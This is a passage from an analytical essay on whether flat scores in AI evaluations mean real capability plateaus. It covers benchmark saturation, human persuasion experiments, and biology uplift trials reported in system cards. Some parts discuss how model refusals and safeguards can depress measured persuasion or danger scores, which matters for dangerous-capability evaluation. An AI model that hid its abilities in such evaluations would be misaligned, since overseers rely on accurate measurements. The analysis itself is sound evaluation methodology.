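Measuring the noise is better than assuming it. Because the two models answered the same questions, an analyst can count the items that only one of them got right. If the better model alone solved 300 of the 10,000 items and the other alone solved 100, the gap is still two points, but its standard error is 0.2 points, half what the formula gives when all the items are counted.

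Human studies involve a similar choice. A persuasion experiment with 3,000 participants and ten policies has 3,000 data points for describing those ten policies, but closer to ten for generalising to other policies. If a plateau depends on which of these aims the analyst picks, the study needs more policies before anyone calls the plateau real.

### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and found that age and size were most consistently related to saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, though that trend was not statistically significant by itself. Developers repeatedly tune models to the same benchmarks, which could explain why older ones distinguish less well between models, but the data can't confirm this.

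Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because of the formula: more items mean less noise, which lowers the index. In the example above, quadrupling the items to 40,000 lowers the index from 0.78 to 0.61 with no change in the scores.

Expert-written benchmarks tended to be less saturated than others of the same age. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and varied wording was no better than templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

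The size result is the most useful one for a human study, because more tasks and topics reduce the noise in each model's score. If participants have already heard the arguments, a new topic may also help more than a new response format.

### Information left in correct answers

Two models that both solve a problem get the same score on it, even if one solved it directly and the other took several wrong turns first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict how well the models do on harder problems.

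The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all solved it, and used the remaining items as the harder test. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items, which covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers then used an item response model to measure each new model's actual ability on the harder items.

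The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two models' correct transcripts for the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the older models, whose abilities they already knew, to establish how a given share of wins translates into a difference in ability.

The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the previous group, as someone would if they took the flat score to mean no progress. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging reduced the mean squared error about fivefold, from 1.37 to 0.26. In units of ability, the typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5. Simpler methods, such as measuring transcript length or asking a judge to score one transcript at a time, were not significantly better than the baseline.

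The baseline is easy to beat if models are improving, and a straight line through earlier generations might have beaten it too. The study therefore shows that the transcripts contain information about ability, but not that reading them is the best way to forecast it. In coding, where pairwise judging did best, the typical error was 0.37, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest models of early 2026. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but not to rank models of similar ability.

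Which information mattered depended on the task. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning made the squared error three to four times as large. Hiding their tool use did the same in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding. Several companies keep their models' reasoning private, so the researchers tested six closed models on coding with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six.

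Pairwise judging failed when the first reasoning models came out in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three older-style models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judge placed between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37, so misreading long, meandering solutions could not fully explain it. Over the whole history, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods in mathematics and science.

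Those reasoning models were the kind of change that ended the ARC-AGI-1 plateau. A judge calibrated on one kind of model is therefore least reliable when a plateau is about to end, and its prediction of "no improvement" is weak evidence if the new model was trained in a new way.

### What carries over to human studies

Past benchmarks give good reason to doubt a plateau near the top of a scale. On GLUE, MMLU and GSM8K, models still differed after their scores bunched together, and a harder test or a corrected answer key revealed the differences. The same could be true of an assistance trial where 95% of participants succeed, particularly if nobody has checked the marking scheme against good models' answers. Epoch AI's experience suggests that a second expert review of a small sample may miss most errors.

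Scores that level off well below the maximum are harder to interpret. The ARC-AGI-1 plateau was real, but it was little help in predicting what a new kind of model could do. If four generations of a chatbot shift opinions equally, far from the end of the scale, that could mean that this way of building chatbots no longer makes them more persuasive. Although that result would describe the tested models well, it would be a poor basis for predicting how the next ones will perform.

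Benchmarks have no equivalent of a human-side limit. Some results in human studies will therefore stay flat however strong the models become, and we can't tell which ones from what happened with ARC-AGI-1. Exposure to the test questions in training raises a model's benchmark score, whereas participants who have used many chatbots may become harder to impress.

Researchers can also compare transcripts in human studies of chatbots, since most of these studies already save the conversations. If two model generations both bring participants to 100 on an opinion scale, their arguments may still differ in accuracy or relevance. Comparing the arguments can help show whether the newer model is better at the task, but not whether it would shift opinions further, because language models' ratings of persuasiveness agree only weakly with people's. A language model used as a judge would need to be calibrated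 on earlier generations whose effects on real participants are known.

Nobody has counted how often benchmark plateaus break, and the famous cases are the ones that did. Akhtar and colleagues used a single snapshot of each leaderboard and left separating lasting saturation from temporary plateaus to future work. Human studies provide even less data, because few teams rerun the same protocol on a new generation of models. If a one-off trial wrongly reports a plateau, the error may go undetected for years unless the team keeps its materials and an unchanged older model available for others to retest.

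## Apply the checks to persuasion experiments

Persuasion has the longest record of any AI ability that researchers measure in human studies. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments with thousands of participants each. One experiment led to a published forecast, which may still be partly right, that AI's persuasive effect would soon stop growing.

### The 2024 forecast

In spring 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 25,982 US adults for their views on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Three-quarters of them had just read a message of about 200 words in favour of the policy, written by one of 24 models. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the most capable included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. A fifth of the participants read nothing, and the rest read a message written by a person.

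A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3), and a curve fitted the data no better than a straight line when size was on a log scale. But the two largest models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

That tie is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. The fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters. With the study's sample sizes for people and messages and a standard deviation of 27 points, a direct comparison would miss a true gap of that size about one time in four. The researchers compared every other model with Claude 3 Opus, so a few ties were likely even if the fitted line was exactly right.

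The response scale probably did not limit the measured effects. The researchers had picked policies on which the average Democrat and the average Republican both held moderate views, to leave room for attitudes to move in either direction.

### An explanation that had reached its own maximum

The forecast of an "imminent ceiling" relied heavily on using a "task completion" score to explain the curve. The researchers gave each message one point for mostly correct English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. They scored 200 messages by hand, found that GPT-4 matched their scores 96% of the time, and then used it to score the full set. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. When the researchers adjusted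 for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored 3. If larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably, and the best models already complete it every time, making those models larger should not make them more persuasive.

This argument treats task completion as a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. But a student and a lobbyist with 20 years' experience could both earn 3 points for a message about veterans' healthcare. The score separates models that write usable messages from models that don't. Among models that all score 3, it is constant, so it can't explain why one persuades better than another or show that none ever will. Once task completion reaches its maximum, it limits only the gains in persuasion that come from completing the task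 better.

The adjusted result is also less precise than it may appear, because size and task completion rise together. If their correlation across models were 0.8, adjusting for one would make the estimate for the other about 1.7 times as uncertain, widening an interval of ±1.4 points per tenfold increase in size to ±2.3. Even if the adjusted slope were zero, a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase would still be consistent with the data. Hackenburg and colleagues also warned that they had not assigned size or task completion at random, so another factor could influence the results.

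A year later, experiments with conversations provided a counterexample. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasion, even though the model has no trouble writing coherently or staying on topic. The same experiments suggested that the number of fact-checkable claims the model made was a mediator, and that number could still increase. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

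### Conversations went further than messages

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a model for nine minutes on average, though some read a 200-word message instead. With GPT-4o, conversation was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive.

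These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much training compute. If model size had grown in step with compute, the 2024 line would predict a gain of about 2 points. The comparison is loose because the two models wrote about different sets of issues in different experiments, but the result fits the 2024 forecast. Static messages may have been close to a plateau while conversations were not.

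In conversations, the growth with scale depended on which models the researchers included.

| Models in the fit | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The last row looks like a plateau among the models the public uses, but its interval is also consistent with steady growth.

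Differences in post-training are a likely reason for the wide interval. The fitted line predicts that a model with 100 times the compute of the largest ones in the study would be 3.19 points more persuasive, which is less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. To test post-training directly, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has roughly 50 times its compute.

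A curve of persuasion against compute can therefore go flat because developers stopped training for qualities that happen to persuade.

To estimate how persuasive the best combination would be, the researchers used machine learning to predict the effect of each mix of model, prompt, training and personalisation. The 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shifts were 26.5 and 15.2 points. Each conversation's prediction came from a prediction model fitted to other conversations, so chance in selecting the top 500 can't explain much of the gain. The average condition was clearly not at a ceiling, though 15.9 is only the best result from the methods they tried.

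### Newer models against an unchanged one

The newest models in the 2025 experiments were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or about college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured how many more people took the chatbot's side than in a placebo group.

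The two rounds can't be compared directly because the design changed between them. In August, every participant on an issue heard the same side, while in November the chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed, and nobody could start out neutral. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 22.4 percentage points in August, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 19.3 in November. That drop may reflect the new design rather than a less persuasive model.

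Grok 4 took part in both rounds, so it can serve as an anchor. Its effect fell from 18.8 to 12.0 points on immigration and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage. The table shows how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4 in the same round.

| Company | August model | Lead on immigration / minimum wage | November model | Lead on immigration / minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 / 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 / 6.0 |
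| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.2 / −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 / 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 3.2 / 2.9 |

All three companies' newer models had a larger lead than their predecessors on both issues. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the changes in lead on the minimum wage have standard errors of up to 2.7 points and none of the changes is twice that large. An anchor also corrects only for things that affect all the models equally. If Claude is especially good with people who disagree, the November design alone would have increased its lead.

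The ranking also depended partly on the scoring. On the minimum wage in August, Grok 4 beat GPT-4.1 when Chen and colleagues counted people as for or against, but came last when they used the full five-point scale.

Two smaller experiments had results that could be mistaken for plateaus. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, and found no significant differences between them after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the intervals were about 15 percentage points wide on either side of the estimates. Claude was 20.3 points ahead of GPT in one condition and 4.4 points behind in another. A study this imprecise would miss most of the differences between models found in the larger experiments.

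In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, some of them written by an 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. Training the model on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments raised the average only to 0.185.

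With about 175 people per condition, the study could reliably detect only a gain at least as large as the one from the earlier stage. The 90% interval for the further gain runs from −0.04 to 0.05, so the last stage could have added up to two-thirds of the earlier gain. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts worked no better than neutral ones. The persuasion-trained model is a positive control for this result. It shifted people's answers to the same questions, so the measure was not simply insensitive.

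The evidence for a capability plateau in conversational persuasion is weak. Open models with the same post-training improve steadily with scale, and developers' newer models appear to be improving relative to an unchanged one. The best case for a plateau is the narrower claim that larger models no longer write more persuasive 200-word messages.

### Whether the scale has run out

The 0 to 100 scale can still separate persuaders of different strengths. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3, the same debaters by 9.7 after coaching, and AI by 13.9. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half still had plenty of room to move toward support.

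The debaters had voted for the ten policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, and the AI argued for the same ones. Policies that are easier to argue for could raise the effect without any improvement in the models, so the 13.9 does not establish progress since 2025.

Saturation is more plausible for people who started out in favour, among whom AI's lead over humans was smaller. Anyone can check in the published data how many of these people answered 100 afterwards. The main comparison of model sizes in 2025 reduced the risk of a ceiling by using ten issues with moderate public support. But the later experiments used 697 issues chosen to cover political debate, and some of these could have been popular enough to cause a ceiling.

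*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, checked for scale limits in two ways. It repeated the analysis without the people who held extreme opinions, and it used ordered beta regression, which models answers at the two ends of a slider separately from those in between. The results stayed largely the same, so the ends of the scale probably weren't driving them.

Moderate support can create a different kind of saturation if it reflects people not having thought much about an issue. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), language models tried to persuade other language models. When the listener had no position to defend, only 6.3 percentage points separated the strongest persuader from the weakest. If people behave the same way, weak and strong models would both succeed on an issue where nearly everyone is undecided, even though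 nobody's answer started near 100. Including some issues on which people hold firm views would show whether this is happening.

Researchers can measure behavior as well as stated opinion. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. Researchers can also measure how long an effect lasts. Five to ten months after the conversations about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Two models that are tied immediately after the conversation could still differ in how much of their effect lasts, and a study that measures opinion only once would not detect that difference.

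### Prompts and refusals

Of the five explanations, under-elicitation has the most direct evidence. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a prompt that told the model to argue with facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. The two GPT models had the following effects, in percentage points:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 (August) | GPT-5 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Argue with facts and evidence | 12.7 | 11.0 |
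| Plain instruction to persuade | 17.1 | 20.4 |

A research group that had used only the facts prompt would have reported that OpenAI's models had stopped improving. The choice would have been reasonable, because that prompt was the best of eight in the 2025 experiments. Results with the plain prompt suggest that the models kept improving, although the change in design between the rounds affects both rows. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 also matched the best result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20.3 points), which had looked clearly stronger when the researchers averaged over prompts. A fair comparison has to try several prompts on each model, because the best prompt for an old model may be a poor one for its successor.

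Refusals have hardly affected the human experiments so far. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote every political message the researchers requested in 2024. Chen and colleagues found that every chatbot complied in August 2025, and they report one conversation in November in which Claude declined to take a side.

Refusals matter more in tests of manipulation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) compared nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. None of the tests used human listeners. In seven, the language model GPT-4.1-mini played the person being persuaded, and in the other two, software judged the text.

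The tests ranked the models very differently. The average rank correlation between tests, excluding one unreliable test, was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most advanced ones. Two tests meant to measure persuasion could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the newest model is an improvement.

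Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which the researchers scored as zero persuasion. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every round of a game in which the persuader has to trick the listener into saying a secret word. When the researchers excluded refusals, the average correlation rose to 0.34.

Some refusals were harder to see. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its texts it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. If the corrections convinced nobody, its overall success rate would be about 33%, and the most persuasive model on this task would look like one of the weakest.

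Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score mixes a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. As developers strengthen safeguards, willingness may fall while ability rises, and the two changes can cancel out, leaving scores flat. The listeners were simulated, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people. But refusals lower a model's score with human listeners too, so a human study should report how often each model argued as instructed and how much it persuaded people when it did.

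### Whether participants have changed

People may be learning to resist AI persuasion, but no experiment described here can show it. The change in design is a simpler explanation than growing resistance for the fall in Grok 4's effect between August and November 2025. GPT-4o appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the policies differed. Their 2026 paper also cites earlier research that found no loss of persuasiveness when messages were labeled as AI-written.

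A team could easily test for a shifting standard by repeating an old experiment. It would give new participants the same policies, questions and prompts as in 2025, with the same open model. A downloaded copy of Llama-3.1-405B stays the same, whereas companies can change or withdraw the models they host. If its effect had dropped from 9 points to 7 among people with similar starting opinions, the team would know that a new model with an effect of 9 points today is more persuasive than the old one.

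### Are there hard limits to persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that persuasion has hard psychological limits, citing the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for convincing others and judging what they say. Someone who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit, so listeners compare a claim with what they already believe and want good reasons before accepting one that doesn't fit.

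Inferring a hard limit from this takes one more step. If only good reasons persuade listeners, and there are only so many good reasons to support a policy, then a more capable model can't be more persuasive than a persuader who has already presented them all.

Choosing the most persuasive of several replies added 2.32 points for the open models but only 0.63 for models with their developers' own post-training. Gains would shrink like this near a limit, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another cause. The developers' models may write more consistent replies, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

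Extra claims may also bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers limited one group of AI persuaders to human speed and message length. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving the AI about as persuasive as the coached debaters. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims would have lowered the effect by 7.5 points. The comparison is rough, because the slower pace may itself have changed how persuasive the AI was, and the two studies extracted claims differently.

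The evidence about false claims points the other way. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people can't filter out false claims, the number of good reasons doesn't limit a persuader who is willing to invent more. But inventing them may not help much. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

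Reading time could also limit persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, or roughly 1,900 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs eight minutes to read that, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the AI wrote twice as much, reading alone would take about 16 minutes. If the effect stopped growing for this reason, that would be a human-side limit specific to 14-minute conversations, and longer ones might still persuade people more.

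A second conversation could separate these possibilities. Everyone would first discuss a policy with the strongest available persuader. A random half would then discuss the same policy with a different strong model, while the other half discussed something neutral. The main analysis would include only people whose answers before the second conversation still had room to rise.

If the second persuader adds several points, the first result was limited by reading time or by the first model's choice of arguments. If it adds nothing, within a margin set in advance, it becomes much more likely that these people can't be persuaded much further on this policy. The 2026 paper lists repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

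A limit on what listeners will accept should also appear with every method of persuasion. If a long conversation, a well-prepared human expert and a written dossier all bring similar people to the same average opinion, the limit probably lies in the people. If one method moves them further, the others had not reached the limit. So far, messages, human experts and AI conversations have had clearly different effects.

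The limit on how far people can be persuaded probably depends on the issue. Dalmiere and colleagues found the largest changes of opinion on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and almost none on whether social networks make people stupid. They suggest that people have firmer views about things they know from daily life, but they did not measure this. Future studies could ask participants how certain they are before the conversation, then check whether better models stop producing larger changes of opinion first among the most certain people. A limit on persuadability would produce that pattern, whereas if the models had run out of arguments, the gains should stop among undecided people as well.

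## Apply the checks to trials of people assisted by AI

AI developers use assistance trials, often called uplift trials, to judge whether a model would help people do something dangerous that they could not do alone. The control group works with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Developers often report the result as a ratio, such as 2.5 times the control group's score. That ratio can level off while both groups' scores are still rising.

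### A ratio with a built-in maximum

Suppose graders score each person's work from 0 to 1 and the control group averages c. The assisted group can't average more than 1, so the ratio of its average to the control group's can't exceed 1/c. If the control group averages 0.25, the highest possible ratio is 4.

| Assisted average | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3 |
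| 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 27 |
| 0.97 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 97 |

If t is the assisted average, the odds ratio is t ÷ (1 − t) divided by c ÷ (1 − c). The odds ratio at least triples with each row of the table, while the gains in t ÷ c shrink from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.3. Someone who saw only t ÷ c would think the AI had nearly stopped improving.

The odds ratio also has problems, because a rubric score isn't a probability and converting it to "odds" only stretches the ends of the scale. If the control average, c, is 0.25, raising the assisted average from 0.97 to 0.98 raises the odds ratio from 97 to 147, though the same grader might change a score by 0.01 on a second reading. The difference between the averages has a maximum too, 1 − c. The simplest precaution is to publish both averages, so that readers can calculate the ratio, the difference or the odds ratio.

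The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the assisted group averages 0.63, the ratio is 2.5 when the control group averages 0.25 and 3.2 when it averages 0.20. If better search engines or more time raise the control group's average, the ratio falls, and so does the highest ratio any future model could reach.

### An alarm set above the maximum

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index of seven AI companies, lists one such trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

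Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times, and the odds ratios are about 2.2 and 5.1.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. But the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have given an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference between the groups, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means an assisted average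 of 0.8, it equals an uplift of 3.2 times.

The unreachable higher threshold did no harm in this case, because Anthropic acted on the lower one, 2.8. It judged the ratio of 2.53 too close to that threshold to rule out the risk and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reports averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8.

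### One task, five models

Anthropic has given a second task to people using successive models, which makes the task unusually useful for studying a plateau. Biologists with PhDs write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders score it on a rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the assisted average for three models and the ratio between the assisted and control averages, so readers can calculate the control averages.

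| Model | Assisted average | Control average | Highest possible ratio | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.305 | 3.3 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.274 | 3.7 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.339 | 2.9 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 3.9 |

The ratio rose by 0.50 and then by only 0.15, but most of this apparent plateau comes from the control group's higher average in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributes that higher average to participants having four days instead of two. The difference rose almost as much the second time as the first, and the odds ratio grew by a factor of 1.7 and then 1.5.

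The extra time also raised the score that assisted participants needed. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times would be an important signal. With the Opus 4.5 control group, that required an assisted average of 0.678, and the participants fell 0.01 short. With the Opus 4 control group, 0.547 would have been enough. But dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 control average would overstate the uplift, because the assisted participants had more time too.

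The graders also counted critical failures, mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail, out of a possible 18. The average was 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview continue the series:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
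| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

If the series had ended with Opus 4.6, the newest model would have scored worse than its predecessor. Anthropic reported average scores of 0.61 for Opus 4.5 and 0.52 for Opus 4.6, and suggested that different time limits might explain some of the gap. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain it. Anthropic described the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control group's, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6, despite a gap of 2.3 failures between the two models. The gap of one failure between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of any real difference.

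The instrument also changed. The Opus 4.5 average was 0.668 in one card and 0.61 in the next, a shift about a third as large as the reported gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic also tightened its benchmark between rounds, from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, because it considers the stricter figure more representative of the obstacles to carrying out a protocol. Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical failures would have met the old benchmark but not the new one. Pass/fail results alone show no change across the five models, even though average failures fell by more than half.

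No participant wrote a complete protocol, as one would expect at these failure rates, so counting only complete protocols would have given every model a score of zero. With 4.3 failures out of 18 critical points, people get 76% of the points right. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. With 9.6 failures it would be about one in a million, and with 1.8 it would be 15%.

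The series stops at Mythos Preview. The card for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, describes other exercises, including a chemistry trial with seven assisted participants and three in the control group. A trial that small can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on expert ratings and a team exercise with no control group. The biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the same as for Mythos Preview. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or lower.

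This is the flattest stretch of the record, but it was also measured with the coarsest instrument. If five experts rate one model 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 and another 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, both medians are 2, although the average rises from 2.0 to 2.4. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That saves effort, but a curve measured only where someone expects a rise can't show a plateau.

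### Nine finishers among 153

Written plans leave out the practical skill that laboratory work takes. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024. The AI made no visible difference, but even the people without it did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. That left so little room for improvement that the pilot could hardly have detected any help from the AI.

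A much larger trial had the opposite problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

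The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. But 144 of the 153 participants failed, so the trial had a floor effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At this success rate, an 80% chance would have required more than 300 people per group.

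The trial rules out the planned effect as a difference but not as a ratio. The planned difference was 21.6 percentage points, well above the 95% interval for the observed difference, which runs from about −9 to 6 points. The planned ratio was 2.15, which is within the 95% interval for the observed ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore shows that few, if any, more novices would finish in eight weeks with AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI doubles a small chance of success.

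The trial was more informative on a task of middling difficulty, which 55.3% of the control group completed. Of the people with AI, 68.8% completed it (P = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. The ratio of the two success rates is only 1.25, but with a control rate of 55.3% it could not have exceeded 1.8. The odds ratio is about 1.8. This was the strongest of several task results, so some of its size may be due to chance.

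### Progress that the main outcome missed

Hong and colleagues then measured how far people got by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. They also fitted an ordered model, which treats the furthest step a person reached like an answer on a rating scale. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

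When few people finish a task, counting the steps they complete can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. In a standard sample-size formula for ordered outcomes, that number is inversely proportional to 1 − Σp³, where p is the share of people at each level. This expression equals 0.17 for a yes-or-no outcome that 6% of people achieve and 0.96 for five equally common levels, so the study with five levels needs less than a fifth as many people. The formula assumes that the AI multiplies the odds of reaching each level by the same factor.

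That assumption is doubtful here. The AI group started more tasks and got further into them, but on one task a smaller share of the AI group than of the control group reached the final step. An assistant might make starting much easier but help little with the last, hardest steps. In that case, a single odds ratio for the whole task would overstate the assistant's effect on completion, the outcome that matters most for safety.

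The count of 21 out of 22 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each step were a separate coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would happen about five times in a million. But anyone who reaches the fifth step has also reached the fourth, so a group with more starters tends to lead at every later step of the same task. The evidence is closer to four comparisons than to 22, and four coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16. Even those four comparisons aren't independent, because they involve the same people.

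The researchers chose this analysis post hoc, when they knew from the trial's results that the main outcome had too few successes to be useful. Other choices might have given weaker results. However, some evidence from outcomes chosen in advance supports the same conclusion. The researchers had registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and the AI group did better on all but one. A further post hoc analysis, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

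These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they don't establish its size. A future trial could preregister the steps and the ordered model, which would remove the most serious doubt with little extra work.

### When people do worse than the model they use

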